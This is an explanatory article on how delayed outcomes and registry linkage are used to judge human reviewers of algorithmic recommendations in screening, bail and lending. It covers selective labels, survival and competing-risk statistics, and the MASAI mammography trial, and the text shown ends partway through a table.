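# Delayed outcomes and registry linkage as evidence about automated decisions and their human reviewers

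## Why the result of a decision arrives late

Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices often let an algorithm recommend a decision and leave the final decision to a human reviewer. A radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already scored, a judge sees a risk score before a bail hearing, and a loan officer sees an estimated chance of default. Whether the reviewer made the decision better or worse usually depends on something that has not happened yet, such as a cancer, an arrest or a missed payment. Researchers mostly collect these delayed outcomes by record linkage, which means finding the same person in both the file of decisions and a registry. A registry is an ongoing record of every cancer, death or conviction in a population.

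This fictional case follows an ordinary order of events. In March 2023 a woman of 58 has a routine mammogram. An AI system rates the image 9 out of 10 for suspicion and recommends further tests. The radiologist takes the area marked by the software for normal dense tissue and clears her. In August 2024 she finds a lump, and a biopsy confirms cancer. The laboratory reports the diagnosis to the national cancer registry, whose staff code it over the winter. In the autumn of 2025 the screening programme receives its yearly extract from the registry, matches it to its own files and finds her diagnosis. By then, two and a half years after the mammogram, the radiologist has read some 17,000 more, assuming about 7,000 readings a year, the median among radiologists in the Norwegian study *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*.

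The March 2023 reading is the index decision, and follow-up starts on that date. The woman's tumour is an interval cancer, which is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled screen.

### Three records, eight combinations

Judging this radiologist requires knowing what the algorithm recommended, what the radiologist did, and what happened to the woman. An archive of only final decisions and outcomes can be used to measure how well the radiologist and the software did together, but not what each contributed. If each record is yes or no, the three combine in eight ways.

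| Algorithm recommended | Reviewer decided | What happened | Result for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Recall | Cancer | No error |
| Recall | Recall | No cancer | Error missed (needless recall) |
| Recall | Clear | Cancer | Error introduced (cancer overlooked) |
| Recall | Clear | No cancer | Error prevented (needless recall) |
| Clear | Recall | Cancer | Error prevented (cancer overlooked) |
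| Clear | Recall | No cancer | Error introduced (needless recall) |
| Clear | Clear | Cancer | Error missed (cancer overlooked) |
| Clear | Clear | No cancer | No error |

A reviewer prevents an error by overruling a mistaken recommendation, misses one by following a mistaken recommendation, and introduces one by overruling a sound recommendation. The algorithm's errors are therefore the missed and prevented ones, and the errors in the final decisions are the missed and introduced ones. Missed errors count equally in both totals, so the reviewer improves on the algorithm exactly when prevented errors outnumber introduced ones. Only the cases in which the reviewer and the algorithm disagreed affect this comparison.

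The fictional radiologist's case belongs in the third row, and real images that would belong there are fairly common. In the Norwegian study, 122 of 305 interval cancers had the highest score the software could give. The researchers ran the software on stored images, so the radiologists who had read them had no warning to overrule.

A plain count of errors treats a needless recall and an overlooked cancer as equally bad, though few patients would. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) weight each kind of error. They give a harmful lenient decision, such as clearing a patient who has cancer or releasing someone who is then arrested again, a weight of one and let the user choose the weight of a needless restriction. A reviewer who stops fifty false alarms but misses one cancer improves decisions under some weights and worsens them under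 others, and follow-up cannot determine which weights are right.

The table also compares the reviewer's decision with the algorithm's recommendation, not with what the same person would have decided alone. A radiologist who agrees with the software may have reached that view independently or simply gone along with it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that it is hard to find out afterwards what the reviewer would have decided alone. Researchers can rerun an algorithm on old cases, but they cannot observe how a loan officer who had its advice would have decided without it.

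A bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad. A reviewer may have good grounds to think that her own judgement is more likely to be right than the model's and still be wrong, because the outcome is partly chance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that any measure of sensible reliance on a model has to start from what the reviewer could know at the time. Evidence from mammography gives this some support. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of cancer in 82 cases.

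### Where the time goes

Part of the delay is the time the outcome takes to happen, which no office can shorten. A tumour grows at its own pace, a released defendant may be arrested only after a year, and a borrower may pay eleven instalments and miss the twelfth.

After an outcome occurs, somebody has to notice it. A small tumour causes no symptoms and can go unseen until the next mammogram, and a crime that nobody reports never comes to light. A bank's computer registers a missed loan payment the next morning, but banks commonly wait until a payment is 90 days past due before calling it a default. If the first instalment is due a month after the loan is made, the earliest possible default comes about four months after the loan.

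Recording an outcome also takes time, because pathologists have to write reports, registry staff have to code them, prosecutors have to bring charges and courts have to reach verdicts. The official reoffending statistics for England and Wales allow one year for a new offence and a further six months for the police or a court to deal with it. The record then has to reach the evaluator, who needs legal permission, an extract from the registry and a way to match it to the decision. In the fictional case, the time from the registry's coding to the match was longer than it would have taken to diagnose the tumour and plan its treatment.

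Evaluators handle the delay by setting a follow-up window, a fixed period after the index decision during which they count outcomes. In breast screening it is usually two or three years. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, counted a woman as healthy after 24 months without cancer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* drew its English sample from women screened in 2016, which allowed three years of follow-up for everyone before the pandemic disturbed the data. For defendants awaiting trial, the window normally runs until the case closes, which can take weeks or well over a year. For people leaving prison, it is commonly one to three years. Lenders testing a scoring model tend to follow loans for 12 to 24 months, although a mortgage can default much later.

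The length of the follow-up window can change whether a reviewer's decision is counted as correct. With a 12-month window, the woman in the fictional case counts as cancer-free, and the radiologist's reading counts as having prevented a needless recall. With a 24-month window, the same reading counts as an error the radiologist introduced.

A bad outcome is also known sooner than a good one, because a cancer settles the case as soon as it is found, while its absence can be confirmed only at the end of the follow-up window. Suppose a screening programme with a two-year window cleared 10,000 women a year ago, and 8 of them have since developed cancer. The only settled cases are those 8, and the other 9,992 are still open. An evaluator who counts only settled cases will find a failure rate of 100%, and one who counts every open case as a success will underestimate the rate. The usual remedy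 is to count only mature cases, those whose whole window has passed. Even among these, some people move abroad or die before the window ends, so censoring (follow-up stops before the outcome is known) and competing events (an event such as death makes the outcome impossible) need separate statistical treatment.

Confirming that nothing was wrong can take even longer. For *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, researchers in Norway looked for cancer-free mammograms that the software had scored in its top 5% and two radiologists had cleared. To confirm the absence of cancer, they required two further negative screening rounds, which meant up to six years of follow-up. By the time such evidence exists, the vendor will probably have replaced the software, so the result will describe a version that clinics no longer use.

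Some programmes publish results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes three successive analyses of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Each analysis covered a different population and different outcomes. The interim analysis, of the first 80,033 participants, reported cancers detected and women recalled at screening, figures that are available within weeks or months of the visit.

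### Outcomes that never arrive

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, the defendant cannot fail to appear in court and has very little chance to commit a new crime. If a bank refuses a loan, there is no loan to repay. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. The "label" is the observed outcome, and the reviewer's choice determines which cases get one. Waiting helps when an event has yet to happen, but not when the decision ruled it out.

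If "detain" replaces "recall" and "new arrest" replaces "cancer" in the table above, the outcome is missing from every row in which the reviewer detained somebody, which is half the table. A judge who detains a defendant against the algorithm's advice prevents an error if the defendant would have offended if released, and introduces one if not, but the files look the same either way.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This algorithm scores an arrested person's risk from age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 hearings and departed from it in 232. In 162 of these, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, so court and police records will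 eventually show whether those people returned to court and whether they were arrested again. In the other 70, the judge required cash bail although the algorithm recommended a signature bond. Some of those people may have paid and been released, but no later record can show how they would have behaved without money at stake.

The 70 unknown cases can change the difference between the judge's and the algorithm's error counts by 140 out of 948, or nearly 15 percentage points. If the person would have offended, the judge was right and the algorithm wrong, and if not, the reverse, so each case can change the difference by two. In D'Amour's general formula, the width of the uncertain range is (1 + *w*) times the share of cases that the reviewer refused and the algorithm would have accepted, where *w* is the weight of a needless refusal relative to a harmful acceptance. Equal weights give *w*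 = 1 and the factor of two above. More cases of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the share would stay the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it by pooling these hearings with the ones in which the judge saw no recommendation.

The same trial design avoids the problem for one comparison, between judges who see the algorithm's advice and judges who don't. Hearings are randomly assigned to come with a recommendation or not, so the two groups have, on average, equal shares of people who would behave well if released. If judges with the advice release more of these people, they must impose cash bail on correspondingly fewer of them. Researchers can therefore work out the difference in errors between the two groups from the outcomes of released people, although the total number of errors in either group remains unknown.

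Most organisations have only their ordinary records. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company that wanted to try machine learning on its loan decisions. He could check the model where it would have refused a loan that the officers had granted, because the repayments were on record. He had no such record for loans that the model would have granted but the officers had refused. A bad loan also costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and does not show up in the lender's records.

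A model trained on such files has the same gap. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it estimates how likely an event is only among people whom a human decision-maker had already picked out. For some groups there may be no outcomes to learn from. New Hampshire's rules, for instance, can make people ineligible for release before trial after an arrest for murder or for an alleged breach of a domestic violence protective order. The same problem arises in child protection. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) examines calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome becomes visible only if a worker screens the call in for investigation.

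Selective labels, where the decision determines whether the outcome is observed, limit most of the evidence on reviewers in courts, banks and public offices. The problem is smaller in cancer screening, because recalled women have further tests and the cancer registry can record later diagnoses in women who were cleared. But cleared women do not have biopsies, so a woman whose slow-growing tumour causes no symptoms during the follow-up period is counted as healthy.

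### Registries

The Danish study covered 272,008 mammograms from 158,732 women. Telephoning that many people two years later would be impractical, and a questionnaire would do badly even with a small group, because the people whose outcomes matter most are often the hardest to reach. Some will have died, others will have moved and may never receive it, and someone with a new conviction has reasons not to return it.

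A registry avoids much of this because hospitals, laboratories or courts routinely report every event of one kind to it, wherever in the territory it happens. If a woman is screened in one town and diagnosed with cancer in another, her cancer is still recorded. Registry staff apply one definition to everybody and usually do not know what an algorithm recommended, so the recommendation cannot influence how they code a case. The Norwegian researchers could therefore start from the outcome. They took all 1,275 screen-detected and interval breast cancers at one hospital between 2010 and 2018 from the Cancer Registry of Norway, and matched each with ten negative examinations of women of similar age from the same year. They then linked the software's scores to the screening results using study numbers in place of the women's names.

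A registry contains only what some authority noticed and wrote down. A conviction database misses crimes that the police never solved, so researchers who want to measure offences have to rely on arrests or verdicts. When evaluators find no entry for a woman in a cancer registry, they conclude that she had no cancer, though she may have emigrated, or a misspelt name may have prevented her records from being linked. These gaps make missed cancers look like correct decisions, so the radiologist or algorithm that cleared the patient appears more accurate than it was.

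## Statistical methods for incomplete follow-up

A longer follow-up window gives a reviewer's errors more time to surface, but it also lets in more bad outcomes that no reviewer could have prevented. The trade-off fits in a short formula:

E(*t*) = *m* · F(*t*) + λ*t*

E(*t*) is the expected number of bad outcomes counted by time *t*. Of the *m* errors present at the index decision, a share F(*t*) has surfaced by time *t*. New events unrelated to any error occur at a rate of λ a year.

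Suppose radiologists in a mammography programme miss 40 cancers. Half of these are diagnosed within one year, 80% within two and 90% within three. Another 10 cancers, which started growing after the mammogram, are diagnosed each year.

| Window | Overlooked cancers found | New cancers | Total counted | Share that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 2 years | 32 | 20 | 52 | 62% |
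| 3 years | 36 | 30 | 66 | 55% |

Extending follow-up to a third year adds 4 overlooked cancers and 10 unrelated ones to the count. A hospital that wants old images to learn from may accept that, but the unrelated cancers make it harder for an evaluator to see differences between reviewers. If a second team overlooks 20 cancers among the same number of women, half as many as the first team, its count is 20 against 30 after one year and 48 against 66 after three. That is only a third lower with the short window and about a quarter lower with the long one. A very short window also has a drawback, because small counts vary a lot by chance.

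The registry records only the total number of cases, here 52. An evaluator who knows from other sources what share of missed tumours surface during follow-up (F, here 0.8) and the rate at which new tumours arise (λ, here giving 20 cases) can calculate the number missed as (52 − 20) / 0.8 = 40. The counts alone hardly distinguish missed tumours from new ones, because slow-growing missed tumours and steadily arriving new ones both add a few cases every year. The distinction is even less clear outside medicine. For example, a borrower who loses his job a year after taking out a loan may have been in an insecure trade all along.

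### Cases whose window is still open

The formula applies only to mature cases, and the shortcuts for open cases can give badly wrong estimates. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) illustrates this with a test of items that can fail, such as vacuum tubes, where the aim is to estimate the share that lasts two years. A first batch of 100 items starts in January 1955. Of these, 70 fail in the first year, 15 fail in the second, and 15 are still working at the end of 1956. A second batch of 1,000 starts in January 1956, and by the end of that year 750 have failed and 250 are still working.

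If the evaluator drops the 250 unfinished items, 15 of the remaining 850 have lasted two years, or 1.8%. Kaplan and Meier call this "an absurd result". It is too low because the dropped items had all survived their first year, while the failures from the same batch stayed in the count. The same mistake inflated the reoffending rate in a widely used data file on COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. If the evaluator instead counts the 250 as survivors, the estimate is 265 of 1,100, or 24%. That is too high if any of them fail in their second year, as half of the first batch's one-year survivors did.

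Counting only mature cases gives 15 of 100, or 15%. This is a fair estimate as long as the evaluator leaves out the second batch's 750 failures along with its 250 survivors. Selecting cases by the date of the index decision, rather than by whether the outcome is known, guarantees this. However, the estimate then uses no data from 1,000 of the 1,100 items.

Kaplan and Meier's method uses the second batch for the year it was under test. Across both batches, 280 of 1,100 items (25.5%) survive the first year. Of the 30 items followed into a second year, 15 (50%) survive it. Multiplying the two proportions gives an estimated two-year survival of 12.7%.

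### The Kaplan–Meier estimate step by step

With exact dates, the evaluator does the same calculation at each event time *t*ⱼ, using *n*ⱼ, the number of cases still under observation just before it, and *d*ⱼ, the number of events at that time. The estimated share of cases still free of the event at time *t* is the product of (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ) over all event times up to *t*, and the estimated risk is one minus this product.

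In Kaplan and Meier's small example, four of eight items fail, after 0.8, 3.1, 5.4 and 9.2 months. The other four drop out of observation while still working, after 1.0, 2.7, 7.0 and 12.1 months.

| Month of failure | Still under observation | Share that gets past this point | Estimated share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 3.1 | 5 | 4/5 | 70.0% |
| 5.4 | 4 | 3/4 | 52.5% |
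| 9.2 | 2 | 1/2 | 26.3% |

Between the first two failures, the number of items under observation falls from eight to five because one has failed and two have dropped out. The two dropouts count in the first row but not the second, so each item contributes only for as long as it was observed. The six-month estimate of 52.5% is about as precise as if six items had all stayed under observation throughout. No items remain after 12.1 months, so there is no estimate beyond that point.

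The Kaplan–Meier estimate is right only if the cases that drop out would have fared like the cases that stay. Kaplan and Meier give an example in which surgeons changed their technique five years before the analysis, so only recent patients, who have the shortest follow-up, had the new operation. An update to a screening algorithm creates the same problem. If a hospital installed a new version a year ago, nobody has yet followed its cases into a second year, and the estimate for that year is based on patients whose images the old version read.

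An evaluator who knows only the follow-up times and whether each ended in an event or a dropout cannot detect a link between dropouts and events. Kaplan and Meier point out that such data always fit a model in which the two are independent, and also many models in which they are not. Further information helps because the evaluator can then group cases by the date of the index decision and compare the curves, or look for a recorded characteristic that explains why people leave and estimate separately for each group it defines.

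### When another event comes first

In screening, the main competing event is death. In lending, early repayment is a competing event. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (Botha and Verster, 2025) lists it among the events that rule out a default.

Suppose evaluators follow 1,000 people for two years, with yearly records and no dropouts. In year 1, 200 people have the outcome and 300 have a competing event. Of the 500 left, 100 have the outcome in year 2 and 150 have a competing event. If the evaluators treat competing events as censoring, the Kaplan–Meier calculation gives a risk of 200/1,000 = 20% in year 1 and 100/500 = 20% in year 2, for a two-year risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. But only 300 of the 1,000 people have the outcome, so the cumulative incidence is 30%.

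Evaluators can find the 30% by counting if no one drops out. Otherwise, they use the Aalen–Johansen estimator. For each event time, they multiply the share of people who have not yet had any kind of event by the fraction of those under observation who have the outcome at that time, and then add the products. In the example, this is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. The Kaplan–Meier figure is higher because its second-year term uses the 80% who had not had the outcome, although only 50% could still have it.

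The 30% is the share of people who actually had the outcome, which a hospital needs for planning its clinics. The 36% estimates the share who would have had it if nothing had removed them first, assuming the removed people would otherwise have fared like the rest. Such an estimate might be useful to someone comparing two radiologists, one of whom sees much older patients. More of the older women die of other causes before an overlooked tumour surfaces, which lowers that radiologist's count of recorded misses for reasons unrelated to her skill.

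*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) treats the choice of how to handle competing events as part of the research question, to be settled before the analysis. A trial of an algorithm might measure its total effect, counting people with a competing event as not having had the outcome. Or it might measure the effect the algorithm would have if the competing event were prevented for everyone. The two effects require different assumptions and methods.

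The gap between the Kaplan–Meier risk and the cumulative incidence depends on when competing events happen as well as how many there are. Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, compares two hypothetical groups of 100 patients. In both, 30 patients relapse and 40 die without a relapse within six years, so the cumulative incidence of relapse is 30%. If all the deaths come first, the Kaplan–Meier risk of relapse is 50%, because the 30 relapses occur among only 60 remaining patients. If all the relapses come first, it is 30%. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* mentions a rule of thumb that analysts should consider a competing-risk method once competing events are at least as common as the outcome. Both groups meet that condition, but Kaplan–Meier overestimates the risk only in the group where the deaths come first.

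Real data show a similar spread. *Risk Stratification and Factors Associated with Heart Failure Hospitalization During Osimertinib Therapy* followed people taking a cancer drug. While they were on treatment, the Kaplan–Meier risk of hospitalization for heart failure at 12 months was only 3% higher, in relative terms, than the cumulative incidence. Over the whole observable period, which included 2,155 competing deaths, it was 17% higher at 24 months and 28% higher at 36 months. The two methods will usually agree closely over two years for a screening programme whose participants are mostly healthy and in their fifties, but they may not for an algorithm that hospitals use on frail patients.

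### Comparing rates between groups

Evaluators often want to know whether outcomes differ between two reviewers, or between decisions made with and without an algorithm, after adjusting for age or risk. This requires a regression model, and when there are competing events, the evaluator must choose which of two kinds of rate to model.

The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which the outcome occurs among people who have not yet had any event. In the example of 1,000 people it is 20% in both years. Analysts usually model it with Cox regression, which estimates how many times higher or lower the rate is for people with a given characteristic, and they treat competing events as censoring. Censoring is correct here. *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026) explains that the cause-specific hazard concerns only people still free of all events, so the estimate needs no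 assumption about how those with a competing event would have fared. The result becomes misleading, as with the 36%, when someone converts this rate into a probability and ignores the rate of the competing event.

A group with a higher rate of the outcome can even have a lower probability of it. Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has a yearly rate of 25% for the outcome and 60% for the competing event. In year 1, 250 people have the outcome and 600 have the competing event. Of the 150 left, about 38 have the outcome in year 2, for a total of 29%. The first group had a lower rate, 20%, but a higher total, 30%. According to *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, this complication led Fine and Gray to develop the alternative in *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk* (1999).

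Fine and Gray changed the denominator. Their rate, the subdistribution hazard, keeps people who have had a competing event in the group at risk, although they can no longer have the outcome. In the first group, the year 2 rate becomes 100 out of 800, or 12.5%, because the 300 people with a competing event stay in. Multiplying as before gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 30%, which is the cumulative incidence. The model then links a person's characteristics directly to that probability:

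1 − F(*t*) = (1 − F₀(*t*))ʰ

F₀(*t*) is the cumulative incidence for a reference person, and *h* is the subdistribution hazard ratio, which the regression estimates. If the reference risk is 30% and *h* is 0.5, the person's risk is 1 − √0.7, or about 16%.

Cause-specific and Fine–Gray models can give very different impressions of the same patients. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, studied patients hospitalized with heart failure in Ontario. For death from heart disease, cancer had a subdistribution hazard ratio of 0.82 in the Fine–Gray model, apparently a protective effect, but a cause-specific hazard ratio of 0.96, practically no difference. The Fine–Gray ratio was lower because patients with cancer more often died of something else first. Austin and colleagues recommend cause-specific models for questions about causes and Fine–Gray models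 for predicting a patient's risk.

By that reasoning, the cause-specific rate is the better starting point for judging a reviewer, because a Fine–Gray model would make a radiologist look better when patients die of other causes. But the cause-specific rate doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect either. *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* warns that when a treatment changes the rate of the competing event, the people still at risk in the two arms become less alike over time. For example, if an algorithm leads doctors to treat more heart disease, more frail patients survive long enough for a cancer to appear. The same paper cautions against using one model to check the other, because they estimate different things and their results can differ without either being wrong.

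### Scoring an algorithm on unfinished cases

Measures of an algorithm's accuracy, such as the share of later outcomes that it flagged, need a yes or no for every case, but some cases have neither at the end of the follow-up window. The usual solution is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, which gives extra weight to cases with known outcomes so that they also represent those that dropped out. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) describes the standard version, which uses a Kaplan–Meier calculation with dropping out as the event to estimate G(*t*), the share of cases that have not dropped out by time *t*.

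- A case with the outcome at time *t*, inside the window, gets a weight of 1/G(*t*).
- A case that reaches the end of the window without the outcome gets 1/G(end of window).
- A case that drops out earlier gets zero.

Suppose an algorithm scores 1,000 people and the window is two years. In year 1, 100 of them have the outcome, and at the end of that year 300 of the other 900 move away. Of the 600 who remain, 60 have the outcome in year 2. The share staying under observation is 600/900, so each of the 600 gets a weight of 1.5. The 100 people with early outcomes keep a weight of 1, because nobody had left yet. The weights add up to 1,000, and the weighted outcome rate is (100 + 60 × 1.5)/1,000 = 19%. Dropping the 300 people who moved away would give 160/700, or 23%.

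The weights also change the algorithm's measured performance. Suppose it flagged 80 of the 100 people with early outcomes and 24 of the 60 with late ones. It caught 65% (104 of 160) without weights and 61% (116 of 190) with them. Early outcomes are often easier to predict, and late outcomes are undercounted without weights because some people moved away before theirs could be recorded. In the simulations of *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026), an unweighted accuracy measure became much more biased as more cases dropped out, while the weighted version stayed near the true value.

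Competing events, such as death, also need separate handling. In *Validation of prediction models in the presence of competing risks*, a methods guide for non-specialists, van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues (2022) count a patient who dies without the outcome as a settled "no". They report that an internationally recommended model of kidney failure overestimated five-year risk in patients with advanced kidney disease by 10 percentage points on average, and by 37 points in the group at highest risk. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they ignored deaths, which inflated the benchmark too, so it could agree with the inflated predictions.

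The guide's example uses 1,000 breast cancer patients aged 70 or over from the Netherlands Cancer Registry. Within five years of diagnosis, 103 had a recurrence and 187 died without one. A simple model had predicted an average recurrence risk of 14%. After allowing for deaths and dropouts, the observed risk was 0.81 times the predicted risk (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.99), so the model's predictions were somewhat too high.

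### When the decision ends the follow-up

Every method in this section, including the Fine–Gray model, uses people still under observation to represent those who have left. *Multiple imputation of missing covariates when using the Fine-Gray model* (2024) notes that analysts usually fit this model with censoring weights when some cases drop out. This substitution fails when people leave for reasons related to the outcome, and in courts and public offices the reviewer's decision is often why they leave.

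Suppose a judge releases 100 defendants, of whom 20 would be arrested if she did not intervene. Halfway through the follow-up window, before any arrests, she notices that some have stopped reporting to the court and jails 10 of those 20. The police later arrest the other 10. If the evaluator treats the jailed defendants as censored, the Kaplan–Meier risk is 10 out of 90, or 11%, and censoring weights give the same answer. If the evaluator treats jail as a competing event, the cumulative incidence is 10%. An algorithm that had correctly predicted 20% would seem to have greatly overestimated the risk under either method, because the judge acted on the same risk that the algorithm predicted.

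The evaluator's options depend on the court's files. Suppose the files list everyone who stopped reporting, and these are the same 20 people. The judge jailed half of them, so each of the 10 who stayed free can stand for two people. The weighted count is 20 arrests among 100 defendants, which is correct. If the judge acted on something unrecorded, such as a worried phone call from a relative, the evaluator cannot identify this group. And if she jailed everyone who stopped reporting, nobody is left free to stand in for them, and the weight would be one divided by zero. Detention from the first day is the extreme case, because there is no follow-up.

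Lillelund and colleagues replace the weights with an explicit assumption about how strongly early dropout is linked to early events. Across 12 datasets in which they had created such a link artificially and knew the true outcomes, their score was on average 12–16% closer to the truth than the weighted one. An evaluator still has to assume the strength of the link because, as Kaplan and Meier showed, it cannot be determined from the times alone.

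A more cautious evaluator can report a range. In the fictional court, the risk is 10% if none of the 10 jailed defendants would have been arrested, and 20% if all of them would have been. Each additional defendant the judge jails on unrecorded grounds widens the range by one percentage point.

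## Randomised trials that wait for the outcome

Statistical adjustment fails when the people who drop out of observation are unlike anyone who stays. Random assignment avoids much of this problem. If chance decides which cases go through the procedure with the algorithm, the two groups start with similar numbers of hidden tumours, and of people who will move abroad or whose names will not match the registry. A difference in outcomes too large to be chance must then come from the procedure. The results take a long time to arrive, because the last follow-up window starts only when enrolment ends.

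### How the MASAI trial worked

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was, as far as its researchers know, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, 106,106 women came for routine mammograms at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. After the radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the other 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and the radiographers did not.

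In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's opinion. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to display only after looking at the images unaided. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

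Sixteen radiologists read the images. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so largely the same people produced both sets of results.

### Three reports

Reading most mammograms once instead of twice could mean missing cancers, and the interval cancers that would reveal this would take years to appear. The researchers therefore monitored an early measure, the number of cancers found at screening, and could stop the trial if the AI group's rate fell to 3 per 1,000 women, against the usual 5. In September 2022, six weeks after enrolment had passed 80,000, they matched the participants to the regional cancer registry. Because the registry was not up to date, they also checked the patient records of every recalled woman. They had preliminary results a week later. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading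 versus standard double reading* (2023) that screening had found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women, and the trial continued.

The second report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), covered all the women. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a detection rate 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were nearly equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

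The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was the last to be reported. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000).

These rates depend on how often Sweden screens. The programme invites women under 55 every 18 months and older women every two years. Just over half of the participants were under 55, so their cancers had only about 18 months to surface before the next mammogram. The shorter interval applies equally to both trial groups and does not distort the comparison between them, but the same way of reading mammograms would give a rate higher than 1.55 per 1,000 in a country that screens every three years.

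The last woman joined on 7 December 2022, so two-year follow-up ended in December 2024. Hernström and colleagues had planned for it to end that month, with six more months for late registrations. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, all participants had completed two years "by December 2025", but that date is probably a slip for 2024 or refers to the end of the analysis. Four years and nine months passed between the first woman's mammogram and the publication of the interval-cancer rate. The researchers are keeping the images so that they can run newer versions of the software on them.

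### What the 20% margin settles

An ordinary trial tests whether a new procedure is better than the old one, while a non-inferiority trial such as MASAI tests whether it is worse by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. MASAI's margin was 20% more interval cancers. The standard group had 93, so this meant about 19 additional women among 53,000. Lång and colleagues chose the margin with the saved readings in mind, so it reflects a judgement about how many additional interval cancers a lighter workload could justify, and someone else could reasonably choose 10%.

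The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end is below 1.20, the trial met its target, and an increase of 20% or more is unlikely. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* stated that the AI procedure "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". The 12% is the difference between the two groups of women in the trial, which does not establish that other women would see any reduction.

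The result was also close. The usual formula for the upper end of the interval is

upper limit = ratio × exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of interval cancers in the two groups. With 82 and 93 it gives the published 1.18. With 84 and 93 it gives 1.21, and the trial would have missed its target because of two more women. An exact tie, 93 against 93, would have given 1.33. Interval cancers are so rare that even 106,000 women left a wide margin of chance, and the AI group had to do about 10% better in the sample to show that the procedure was not 20% worse.

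### 76 more cancers found, 11 fewer surfacing later

The trial's clearest gain was in programme sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found:

AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Standard group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Gommers and colleagues give a p-value of 0.031 for this difference, which reflects 76 more cancers found at screening with AI-supported reading and only 11 fewer found afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in total in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Chance alone would produce a gap of 65 or more only about 2% of the time.

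One explanation is earlier detection. The standard group may have just as many tumours, but about 65 of them were too small or slow-growing to cause symptoms within two years. Those women will be diagnosed later, perhaps at a more advanced stage. The other explanation is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the patient. Doctors treat nearly all detected cancers, so nobody can tell which ones were harmless. A woman whose harmless tumour is removed has unnecessary surgery and perhaps radiotherapy.

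Overdiagnosis inflates sensitivity because each harmless tumour found at screening adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. If the AI procedure had found its 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the reported gain would therefore have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

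The published counts help identify which cancers make up the surplus, and subtraction gives the figures for groups that the reports do not list directly. Pathologists divide invasive cancers, which have grown into the surrounding tissue, into molecular subtypes. Luminal A tumours generally have the best prognosis and less often become interval cancers. In situ cancers have not yet broken out of the ducts or lobules where they started, and some never will.

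| Type of cancer | At screening, AI / standard | Interval, AI / standard | Total, AI / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, not luminal A | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 |
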